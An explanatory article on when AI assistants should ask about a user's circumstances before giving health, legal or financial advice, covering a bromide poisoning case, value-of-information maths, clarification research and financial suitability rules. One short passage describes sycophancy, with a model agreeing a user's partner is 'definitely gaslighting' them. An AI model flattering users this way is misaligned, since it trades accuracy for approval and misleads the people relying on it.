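# When an AI Assistant Should Ask About a User's Circumstances Before Recommending

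## What does it mean to gather a user's circumstances before recommending?

People ask AI assistants, like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, what to do about their savings, symptoms, landlords and jobs. The right answer often depends on facts they left out, such as what they owe, which medicines they take or how soon they will need the money. A user's circumstances are the facts that affect what advice is good for that user. An assistant can gather them before it recommends anything, usually by asking, or it can answer from what the user has already said, which is faster and in many cases fine. Financial advisers, doctors and lawyers face the same choice with every client.

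### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood tests seemed to show far too much chloride, but the reading was false. His blood contained so much bromide, which is chemically similar, that the standard laboratory test registered it as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over a three-week stay.

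Once he was well enough, he explained what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised that everything he found was about reducing sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can take chloride's place, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide from the internet for three months. His doctors thought the advice was probably about some other use, such as cleaning.

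They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and they too got an answer that included bromide. The answer came with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know, "as we presume a medical professional would do".

The man was certainly poisoned, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they would never know exactly what it told him. He may or may not have said that he meant to eat the bromide, and he may have ignored a warning. The doctors' own test is evidence that one model, now very old, could answer a question like his without finding out what the answer was for, but it doesn't show how often that happened. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) noted that newspaper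 headlines went a good deal further than the doctors had. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, under which its products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Medical professionals, too, may not ask about circumstances as often as presumed. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models and found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then free to all users, failed to seek needed context less often than older models or the physicians did. Doctors may well ask more in person than in written replies, but even a doctor who asks may not find out. The man with bromism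 did not report taking anything when he first arrived at the hospital.

### Information and recommendations

A user who asks "Should I buy an index fund?" is requesting a consequential recommendation, meaning advice to a particular person to do something whose failure would cause serious loss or be hard to undo. No single answer to that question is good for nearly everybody. "What is an index fund?" does have such an answer, which is that it is a fund that holds the shares in a market index, such as the S&P 500, in proportion. That explanation is not a consequential recommendation because it doesn't advise anyone to do anything. A film recommendation does give advice, but it isn't consequential because a bad film wastes only an evening.

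Experts who comment on AI and money tend to draw the line in about the same place. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT whom Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, interviewed for the Associated Press, encourages people to use AI "to explain and define", and his examples are what the stock market is and how a mutual fund differs from an index fund. The financial planner Bobbi Rebell, in the same story, is warier of advice from AI: "It doesn't really know your life; it's not asking you all the questions." (Regulators have their own legal line between information and advice, with its own tests.)

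The line between requesting information and requesting a recommendation is not always clear, as the bromide case shows. "What can chloride be replaced with?" is clearly a request for information, and a chemistry student could ask it and get a correct reply. But the man treated what he read as a recommendation and ate bromide. An assistant therefore has to consider what the person is likely to do with the answer, as well as how the request is worded.

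In June 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* (Robinson, 2026) puts the number who ask it about money at over 200 million a month. According to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health-related reason, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Financial use is less common. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) describes a Gallup survey in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI tools.

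It is harder to tell how much of this is consequential. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that "practical guidance" was the largest category of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026, at 28.1%, but that category includes tutoring and how-to questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower category, conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives. These made up roughly 6% of a large sample, and the most common topics were health and careers. That small share still represents many conversations, but plenty of them will have been about low-stakes things.

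### What can be missing

An underspecified request leaves out something the right answer depends on, which may be the intended meaning of ambiguous wording or a fact about the user. For example, a user who types "how do I fight this charge?" may have an unfamiliar payment on a credit card or a court summons. The question "Should I put my savings into an index fund?" is clear, but the right answer may be different for a 25-year-old with a steady job and a 64-year-old who retires in March.

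If two users send the same words and mean the same thing by them, but should get different answers, the assistant is missing information about their circumstances, not about what they mean. The chloride question is an example, because one person is cleaning and another is salting his dinner, but both mean the same thing by "chloride" and "replace".

A clarifying question is any question the assistant asks the user in order to answer better. It can resolve ambiguous wording or supply a missing fact about the user. Ambiguity tends to be visible in the sentence, but "should I put my savings into an index fund?" looks complete even though the answer depends on when the user will need the money. The assistant has to know enough about investing to realise this, and then see that the user hasn't mentioned it. Context seeking means noticing that a needed fact about the user is missing and asking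 for it. Missing facts about the person, far more than ambiguous words, make personal advice go wrong in the way that concerns advisers and doctors.

Such facts fall into four rough kinds.

| Kind of fact | Money | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The savings are for a house next year, or for retirement in thirty | A patient with a bad knee wants to run again, or only to sleep without pain | A tenant wants to stay in the flat, or to leave with the deposit |
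| Constraints | A credit card debt at 25% interest | No way of getting to a clinic three times a week | No money for a lawyer beyond a first letter |
| Risk tolerance and capacity for loss | Would a 30% fall cause a panicked sale? Does next year's rent depend on the money? | Will a pianist accept a small chance of nerve damage from hand surgery? Is there another way to earn a living? | Would a claimant give up a certain settlement for a trial? Could they pay the costs of losing? |
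| Facts that make an option dangerous | The "investment platform" was the suggestion of someone the user met online | A user who asks about ibuprofen takes a blood thinner | A user who is thinking of pleading guilty to a minor charge is not a citizen, and could face deportation |

The third row covers risk tolerance and capacity for loss, which people often confuse. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty or loss a person is willing to accept. Capacity for loss is how much they can lose without serious harm to their way of life, regardless of what they are willing to risk. Someone who enjoys gambling but needs their savings for next year's rent has high risk tolerance and almost no capacity for loss, while a nervous millionaire has low tolerance and high capacity. An assistant that asks only "How do you feel about risk?" will give the gambler terrible advice, which the gambler will welcome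 because it matches their appetite for risk.

A single fact from the last row of the table can rule an option out, whereas goals and constraints mostly shift the balance between options. People can often say what they want and what they can afford, but they are least likely to volunteer this kind of fact because they may never have heard of the danger. For example, someone who takes blood thinners and asks about ibuprofen probably doesn't know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

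### What an assistant can do with an incomplete request

Suppose a user writes: "I have $20,000 in savings. Should I put it in an index fund?" The assistant has five options.

The assistant can answer generically, saying that a broad index fund is a cheap way to own shares, that shares have tended to beat cash over long periods, and that they can fall sharply over short ones. This answer is accurate, takes about a minute to read, and will be enough for many users, but it leaves each user to work out whether they are an exception.

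A conditional answer says what to do in each of the likely cases and lets the user pick the one that fits. For example, it might suggest paying off any credit card debt first, keeping the money in a savings account if the user will need it within a few years, and otherwise putting it in an index fund. The user gets advice without having to disclose anything or wait. But the number of cases can grow quickly. Three yes-or-no facts make eight combinations and five make thirty-two, although in practice many lead to the same advice, since paying off an expensive debt comes first whatever else is true. The user also has to recognise their own case, which is easy when the question is "do you have credit card debt?" but hard when it is "is your pension adequate?"

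Alternatively, the assistant can give a provisional recommendation first and then ask the question most likely to change it, which here might be "Will you need any of this money in the next few years?" Every user then gets an answer, but some will buy the fund without reading the question.

An assistant that asks first waits for the user's reply before recommending, so it doesn't have to guess their circumstances. Answering takes time and patience, and the user has to tell a company something private. They gain nothing from this if the recommendation would have been the same anyway.

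Finally, the assistant can decline to recommend and refer the user to a professional. This may be the cautious choice when the danger is grave and the assistant cannot judge it, but it only helps people who can get to the professional, and a good part of the audience would end up with no advice. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of recent users of AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. Financial advice follows the same pattern. In Kemp's figures for Americans who had sought financial guidance, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" worked with a professional adviser, compared with 14% of the "financially stressed". The stressed group was somewhat more likely to use AI.

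The bromide case is usually described as a failure to ask. A question would have been a good idea, and so would a one-sentence conditional answer saying that bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products but never in food. That answer would have covered the danger without delay, even for a user who preferred not to explain himself. ChatGPT 3.5 gave the doctors the generic answer and reduced the condition to "context matters".

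### Facts the assistant already has

An assistant may not need to ask if it already has the facts from another source, such as stored notes from earlier conversations or accounts the user has connected. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers link ChatGPT to their bank and brokerage accounts. Quartz (2026) reported that the access is read-only, so ChatGPT can analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot move money. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the same kind of link to medical records and to Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data.

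For some kinds of fact, checking a user's records works better than asking. A user may forget a medicine or be vague about a debt, and a complete record includes both. Records also help show the user's capacity for loss. They are much less useful for learning goals, since a balance of $20,000 looks the same whether it is for a house or for old age, and a transaction history gives at most a hint of risk tolerance. Stored facts also go out of date, so a note from last year that the user has a steady job may be worse than no note.

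The circumstances that matter are not always the user's own. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter who asks about her father's dizziness needs advice that fits his medicines, but the records she has connected to the assistant list her own. Many people may not want to connect any records. Kikuchi and colleagues found that, among Americans who use chatbots for health, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

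Knowing more about a user can also make sycophancy more likely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and users who explain their hopes reveal which answer they would like. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The model may have pages of detail about the relationship, but only from the user's side.

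## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve the advice by more than the question costs. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a measure of that improvement. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes when someone learns a fact before making a choice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), and apply it to AI agents that can either ask a question or commit to an answer. Their rule is:

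net value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now − cost of asking

"Expected value" means the average over the possible cases, weighted by how likely each one is. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user's circumstances are θ, and U(θ, a) be how well action a turns out in those circumstances. The best choice now has expected value V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a). Suppose the user would give answer y to a question with probability p(y), and the best choice after hearing it has expected value V(b | y). If c is the downside of asking, measured on the same scale as U, the question has a net value of Σ p(y) V(b | y) − V(b) − c. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or recommends straight away if no question has a positive one.

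### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether to put £20,000 of savings into a share fund but doesn't say when they will need the money. The figures below are invented and compare each option with leaving the money in a savings account.

| | Doesn't need the money soon (70%) | Needs the money soon (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund | +£3,000 | −£4,000 | +£900 |
| Savings account | £0 | £0 | £0 |

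An assistant that has to recommend at once should choose the fund, because its expected value is £900 and the savings account's is zero, but 30% of users will then lose £4,000. If it first asks whether the user will need the money soon, and gets a true answer, it can recommend the fund to the 70% who say no and the savings account to the rest. The expected value rises to 0.7 × £3,000 = £2,100, so the answer is worth £1,200, which is the 30% chance of needing the money times the £4,000 loss that the question prevents.

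Suppose answering takes £5 worth of the user's time, and 10% of users close the chat without replying, get no advice and leave their money where it is. The expected value with the question is then 0.9 × £2,100 − £5 = £1,885, which is £985 better than recommending the fund to everybody. The gain falls to zero if about 57% of users leave. But if the users who leave buy the fund anyway, they are no worse off than if the assistant had never asked, and asking is worthwhile unless nearly everybody leaves.

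People also give wrong answers, perhaps because they have forgotten about a tax bill. If 10% of answers are wrong in either direction, 66% of users will say they don't need the money soon, and about one in 22 of those will be mistaken. If the assistant recommends the fund to that 66% and the savings account to everyone else, the expected value is £1,770, so the answer is worth £870 before costs.

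If the amount is £20 instead of £20,000, the gains and losses are a thousand times smaller. A true answer is then worth £1.20, so a question that takes up £5 worth of the user's time is not worth asking.

### Which answers are valuable

A question can improve a recommendation only if some possible answer would change it. Asking whether the £20,000 came from wages or a gift might be friendly, but the recommendation would be the same either way. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, and add that such a question may still do some good as politeness. An assistant can apply the test without numbers by working out what it would recommend after each likely answer and dropping the question if the recommendations match.

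If asking places no burden on the user, getting an honest answer can't make the expected outcome worse, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and recommend what it would have recommended anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best action each time. Any argument against asking must therefore rest on the burden of the question, which for Tang and colleagues includes effort, interruption and loss of privacy, or on the assistant handling the answer badly.

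Higher stakes justify more questions. Dong and colleagues gave an agent two guessing games. Identifying an animal earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, in a game based on real conversations between doctors and patients, earned 10. In their example, the agent lost 0.05 points for each question in both games. It kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a method that stops at a fixed level of confidence would have stopped.

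The loss that the user cannot undo matters most. If the user in the worked example could cancel the purchase within a month for £50 and would realise in time that they needed the money, the answer would be worth only 0.3 × £50 = £15.

Easy corrections have a similar effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their system, REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions, such as those whose answers depend on the year, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. That would work for a user who reads "buy the fund" and replies that they are buying a house in March, but not for the person on blood thinners who asks about ibuprofen, because they don't know that anything needs correcting.

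### Conditional answers and emergencies

A conditional answer can provide most of the value without another turn. If all users correctly judge which case applies to them, advice to buy the fund unless they will need the money soon is worth the full £1,200, less a few seconds of reading. If 10% misjudge in either direction, it is worth £870. A question would be worth £688 (0.9 × £1,770 − £5 − £900) if the same 10% answered it wrongly and another 10% of users left.

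Asking works better than giving a conditional answer when users know a fact, such as the size of their pension, but can't judge what follows from it. A conditional answer can also backfire because the assistant can't stop users from sorting themselves into the wrong group. If it asks instead, it can disregard answers that it knows to be unreliable. In the worked example, plain advice to buy the fund would serve users better on average than a conditional answer if more than about 36% of them chose the wrong group.

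Few systems seem to choose among inferring what the user means, listing the possibilities and asking. Tang and colleagues mention one, AQuA, which chooses among them based on how ambiguous a question about an image is.

In an emergency, an assistant should give the urgent instruction before asking questions. If a user writes that their father has crushing chest pain and is sweating, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance, whatever his age and medical history. Asking first could not change that advice, and the delay could kill him. Questions become useful once help is on the way. For example, an aspirin allergy would affect what the family should do while they wait.

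If the assistant can't tell whether there is an emergency, it can first say what to do if there is one ("if he is short of breath or the pain is spreading, call an ambulance now") and then ask its question. Requiring it to estimate the value of a question before each such reply would be unwise, since the estimate might be wrong. Tang and colleagues exclude escalation from their calculation when a protocol requires it, because the agent has no real option of staying silent.

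### Reducing uncertainty is not the same as improving the decision

Many systems choose questions by a simpler measure, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible cases have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one case is certain, and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer:

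information gain = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y)

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed information gain in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment provides. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes him as saying that it suits cases where the goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An assistant making a recommendation, however, has to reach a decision.

Three questions about the £20,000 show how far the two measures can differ. For the third, suppose that 1% of users heard about the fund from a stranger online, and that for them it is a scam that takes the whole £20,000. For everyone else, its expected value is still £900.

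| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information gain | Value of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the money a gift? | 50% | 1 bit | £0 |
| Will you need it soon? | 30% | 0.88 bits | £1,200 |
| Did a stranger online suggest the fund? | 1% | 0.08 bits | £200 |

An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the gift first, although that is the only useless question of the three, and about the stranger last. It would also treat £20 and £20,000 alike, since the information gain is the same for both. This measure undervalues rare dangers most, because asking about a fact that is true of one user in a hundred yields little information on average, even if the answer would save that user from ruin.

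Statisticians who design experiments have long known about this difference. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Lindley himself with formalising the broader approach, in which the designer picks a measure of usefulness to suit the experiment's purpose. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) uses the value of information under another name, "decision utility gain", which it defines as the improvement in the expected utility of the best decision.

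Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their measure, in which asking carries no penalty and the only reward is being sure of what the user wants. These conditions nearly hold in a guessing game, where information gain works well. Elsewhere it tends to produce too many questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two variants that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR but gave answers of about the same quality.

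### How systems estimate when to ask

The idea of weighing whether to ask a question or act at once is older than today's language models. According to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), Paek and Horvitz described dialogue systems in 2000 that keep a probability for each thing the user might mean, then ask or act depending on which has the higher expected utility.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, brought the value of information into research on clarifying questions. They collected 77,097 posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, each paired with a reader's clarifying question and the reply. In one of their examples, a user needs help with a setting on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. A question about the make of the wifi card is bad because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether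 the user has one exact version is too narrow because the helper learns little from a "no".

Their model scored each question by multiplying the probability of each answer by how much more complete that answer would make the post, which is not quite the same as how much it would improve the solution. The score didn't subtract the burden of asking or the value of answering immediately, so it can be used to rank questions but not to decide whether to ask any. The ranking was also hard to check because experts often disagreed about which question was best. When pairs of experts chose the best of ten questions for a post, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although they mostly accepted each other's choices as reasonable.

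Recent systems often decide whether to ask by looking for signs of uncertainty in the models themselves. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) puts the same request to five language models, groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If the entropy reaches 0.45, the request is treated as needing clarification. With natural logarithms, one differing answer among the five gives 0.50, so any disagreement is enough. The procedure then picks the question whose simulated answer brings the models closest to agreement. Running five models for every message would be expensive, so *CLAIM* uses the procedure to produce training examples for a single model.

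Disagreement between models is a poor guide to whether a user's circumstances are missing. Five models asked for a good film may name five different films, which does no harm. Asked whether to put savings into a share fund, they may all give the same sensible general answer without the information that the user retires in March. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree while essential information is missing, so they add one model that judges whether the request is complete and another that settles conflicts between that judgement and the disagreement signal. On CLAMBER, a general test of whether a request needs clarifying, a version trained on disagreement alone was right 48.6% of the time, and one trained on the completeness judgement alone was right 51.4% of the time. Combining them raised this to 62.0%, and further training raised it to 65.2%, which still leaves about one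 decision in three wrong.

Information gain can nevertheless help when the task is to find out what someone wants done. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask the questions that revealed most about a simulated customer's goal. They attached it to five agents that handle retail and airline requests, and average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions, and average success fell to 23.0%.

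Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. Success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to redundant exchanges distracting the agent. Too many questions can therefore make the final answer worse, even if the user doesn't mind answering them. They say an agent should weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user, but their measure of information gain doesn't include that burden.

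Other systems estimate the value of information directly, by simulation. Dong and colleagues have a language model assign a probability to each thing the user might need. For each candidate question, the model predicts how a user with each need would reply, revises its probabilities after each predicted reply and finds the best action. The agent then compares the average result of asking with the result of acting now. REVOIR works much like this but isn't limited to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. It keeps a few guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language, and predicts an answer for each.

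In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini do more general reasoning about ambiguous questions, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

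A third approach avoids explicit estimates. The system in *When to Ask, When to Answer* is trained with a fixed penalty for each question and a reward for the final answer, so it learns from experience when a question is worth asking. The information gain of each question is only one of its inputs.

### Where the probabilities and values come from

The worked example assumed a 30% chance that the user needs the money soon. A real assistant has to estimate that probability from what it knows about people in general and what the user has said, and the estimate may be poor. Dong and colleagues compared their models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right. The match was reasonable for guessing animals but worse for medical diagnosis, where a mistake would do more harm.

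Bad estimates can also make an agent ask too many questions. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did well when the penalty for each question was small. When the penalty was 0.20 points, it finished with −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly should do at least as well as one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

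A rough estimate is often enough. In the worked example, where asking takes £5 worth of time and 10% of users leave, the question is worth asking if the chance of needing the money soon is between about 7% and 99%, so an assistant doesn't have to know whether it is 20% or 40%. Precision matters in marginal cases, where the choice between asking and answering makes little difference.

A more serious problem arises when the system leaves a possibility out of the calculation. A system that keeps only five guesses about the user may omit the one-in-a-hundred chance that the user is dealing with a scammer, and it will then assign no value to asking about the stranger. Looking only one question ahead causes a related error. Asking whether the user has any debts may not change the recommendation much by itself, but it leads to the question of what interest they pay, which can.

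The value of a question depends on what the user cares about. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood matters more, though the food might otherwise seem the better thing to ask about. An assistant may therefore need to know something about the user's goals before it can tell which other facts are worth asking about. The same researchers trained an assistant to ask valuable questions and tested it with 76 people, who got closer to a target image with fewer questions. Most of the other experiments described here used simulated users instead of real people, but this one involved low stakes, since a disappointing picture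 is much easier to put right than a lost deposit.

Researchers choose the values in their experiments, as Dong and colleagues did when they made a correct diagnosis worth ten correct animals. The worked example similarly gives a pound lost the same weight as a pound gained. Suppose instead that the user has little capacity for loss, so each pound lost counts twice as much as a pound gained. The fund's expected value becomes 0.7 × £3,000 − 0.3 × £8,000 = −£300, and the savings account becomes the best recommendation without asking. The answer is now worth £2,100, because the assistant can use it to tell when the fund is safe to recommend.

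Some users would not accept a serious chance of ruin for any expected gain. Tang and colleagues allow for this with a separate limit that bars an agent from any action whose chance of severe loss is above a set level, however good the average outcome. Someone still has to decide what counts as severe. When a person's life savings are at stake, that depends on what else they have to live on.

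## What must a financial adviser find out first, and does that duty reach chatbots?

A financial adviser has to find out what else a client has to live on before recommending an investment. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all impose this duty, which they call suitability. The adviser must learn enough about the client to judge what fits, and may recommend only that. The duty applies to financial firms and mostly not to the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people ask their chatbots the same questions.

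### The facts an adviser must gather

American brokers work from a list in *2111. Suitability*, a rule of FINRA, the private body that oversees them. The rule names nine parts of a customer's "investment profile": age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how much cash they may need at short notice) and risk tolerance. The profile also includes anything else the customer chooses to disclose. For recommendations to ordinary households, *Regulation best interest*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, has replaced FINRA's rule. It has the same list and also forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care that brokers and investment advisers owe their clients adds debts, marital status and current income.

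Under FINRA's rule, a broker must try to obtain each of the nine facts unless it can document a specific reason why that fact doesn't matter. An assistant that follows the value of information asks nothing by default, and adds a question only when the answer seems useful enough to justify the trouble of asking. Asking all nine questions would be absurd for a £20 purchase. With someone's retirement savings, though, nine questions are little trouble by comparison, and a fixed list helps with the error that a calculation handles worst, which is leaving out a possibility altogether. The list is itself incomplete, since none of the nine facts would reveal that a stranger online suggested the investment, unless the customer happened to mention it.

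Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, a firm must learn about the client's financial situation, their objectives, and their knowledge and experience of the kind of investment in question (*Assessment of suitability and appropriateness and reporting to clients*). Article 54 of a supplementary regulation, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, specifies that the firm must know, where relevant, the source and size of the client's income, their assets and regular financial commitments, how long they wish to hold the investment, and what it is for. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and they are now in the handbook of its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as *COBS 9A Suitability*. A parallel FCA rule in COBS 9 covers business outside MiFID.

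Unlike the American list, the European and British rules list risk tolerance and "ability to bear losses" separately, and a recommendation has to respect both. An adviser therefore can't lawfully recommend a volatile fund to a client who loves risk but needs the money for next year's rent, even if the client pushes for it. A separate FINRA provision has a similar effect, requiring a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe that the customer can afford the commitment.

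COBS 9A also requires a firm to ask questions that clients are likely to understand and to look out for obvious inaccuracies in the answers. The firm can rely on what a client tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm that gives continuing advice must keep its information current. Under Article 54, a firm that periodically reassesses suitability must do so at least once a year. For investments sold as insurance, the FCA forbids a firm to ask a client again for certain facts the firm has already collected.

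Most of this would carry over to an assistant that stores notes about its users, and so would the rule for someone who acts on another person's behalf. Under that rule, the firm considers the finances and goals of the person who owns the money, but the knowledge and experience of the person who acts for them. For example, a daughter who handles her father's savings would describe his income and plans, but her own understanding of investments.

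### When a firm may ask less

A firm must ask the full set of questions only when it recommends something to a particular client or manages the client's money. European and British firms may ask less when they sell something without advice or only carry out an order. Since April 2026, British firms have also been able to offer targeted support, in which they make one suggestion to a group of similar customers.

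| Service | What the firm must find out | If the facts are missing or don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals, risk tolerance | No recommendation |
| Targeted support (UK) | Whether the client belongs to a group that the firm has defined in advance | No suggestion meant for that group |
| Sale without advice, for example of a complex product | Knowledge and experience only | A warning, after which the client may go ahead |
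| Execution-only order for a simple product | Nothing | Not applicable, but the firm warns every client that it has made no check |

The lighter test in the third row, called appropriateness, covers only whether the client can understand the risks, so a well-informed client would pass it even when investing money needed for next year's rent. Execution-only service requires no test, but Article 25 restricts it to simple products, such as listed shares and ordinary funds, and to orders the client initiates.

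Suppose the saver with £20,000 finds an index fund on a trading platform and buys it. The platform can usually take the order without asking when she will need the money. An adviser who recommended the same fund would have to ask, even though the saver's risk of loss is the same, because the saver is relying on the adviser's judgement rather than choosing the fund herself. This is a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, but it means the law requires questions when someone recommends a purchase and largely ignores how risky the purchase is for the buyer.

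Under COBS 9A, a firm that doesn't obtain the required information from a client "must not recommend" investments to that client. An official question-and-answer document on MiFID II, which Better Regulation reproduces, confirms that this applies when a client is unwilling to disclose their finances in full. However, the firm decides how much it needs to know in light of the service it is providing, so narrow advice may need fewer facts. A client who refuses to discuss her debts can also still buy a fund by asking the firm to arrange the purchase without advice. In that case, the FCA expects the firm to get her instructions confirmed in writing and to bear her best interests in mind.

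This rule therefore bars an adviser from one of the five ways of handling an incomplete request. It is unlawful to make a provisional recommendation and then ask a question if the missing fact is necessary. The adviser can still give a generic answer. FINRA exempts explanations of risk and diversification, historic returns, estimates of retirement needs and standard models of how to divide money between shares and bonds, so long as the broker doesn't recommend a particular security. This is close to the everyday distinction between information and advice, but it depends partly on whether the broker names a product, even though the move from cash into shares matters far more than the choice of fund for someone who retires in March.

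### A suggestion on limited facts

Targeted support is the closest thing in financial regulation to a rule for asking only a few questions. The FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* describes its purpose as helping people at scale "on the basis of limited information". The FCA's board confirmed the rules in February 2026, according to the page for its policy statement *PS25/22*, and they took effect on 6 April.

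A firm starts with a situation that many of its customers share. It then defines one or more groups, which the FCA calls consumer segments, and assigns one ready-made suggestion to each. Where personal facts matter, the definition must list "including characteristics", all of which a client must have, and "excluding characteristics", any one of which rules the client out. The firm may match clients to a group using information it already holds, information it collects, or both.

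As a hypothetical example, a bank might notice that many customers have kept large sums in current accounts for years. It could suggest a diversified fund to those who would still have an emergency reserve after investing, and exclude anyone who has expensive debt or will need the money within five years. The bank can see some of this in its records and would have to ask about the rest. It should consider defining another group for the customers it excludes or, where that isn't practical, pointing them to other help, such as the MoneyHelper guidance service. In some cases, a firm doesn't need any personal facts. The FCA's example is a customer who holds a product when an equivalent with lower charges is available.

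The structure resembles a conditional answer, except that the firm assigns users to groups. This reduces the risk that users put themselves in the wrong group, and the excluding characteristics direct attention to facts that make an option dangerous. The firm may fill gaps with assumptions about the group if they are reasonable and it has evidence for them.

The FCA also limits how much a firm can find out. A firm must not define a group in so much detail that it amounts to the comprehensive review a full adviser would carry out. This is partly because a client who has answered fifteen questions about income, debts and family will reasonably assume that the suggestion takes everything into account. Questions can therefore make a user trust the advice more than it deserves, a drawback that the decision theory leaves out. The same could happen with an assistant that asks several sensible questions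 and then gives its stock answer.

A firm can't use the limited format to justify ignoring what a client tells it. CMS's *Targeted support*, a law firm's summary of the rules, explains that the firm must withhold a suggestion if it knows, or should know, that the suggestion might not suit that client, for instance because of something the client mentioned unprompted. The regime is too new to have much of a track record, and it can only work for situations common enough that a firm has prepared for them.

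### Do advisers use what they learn?

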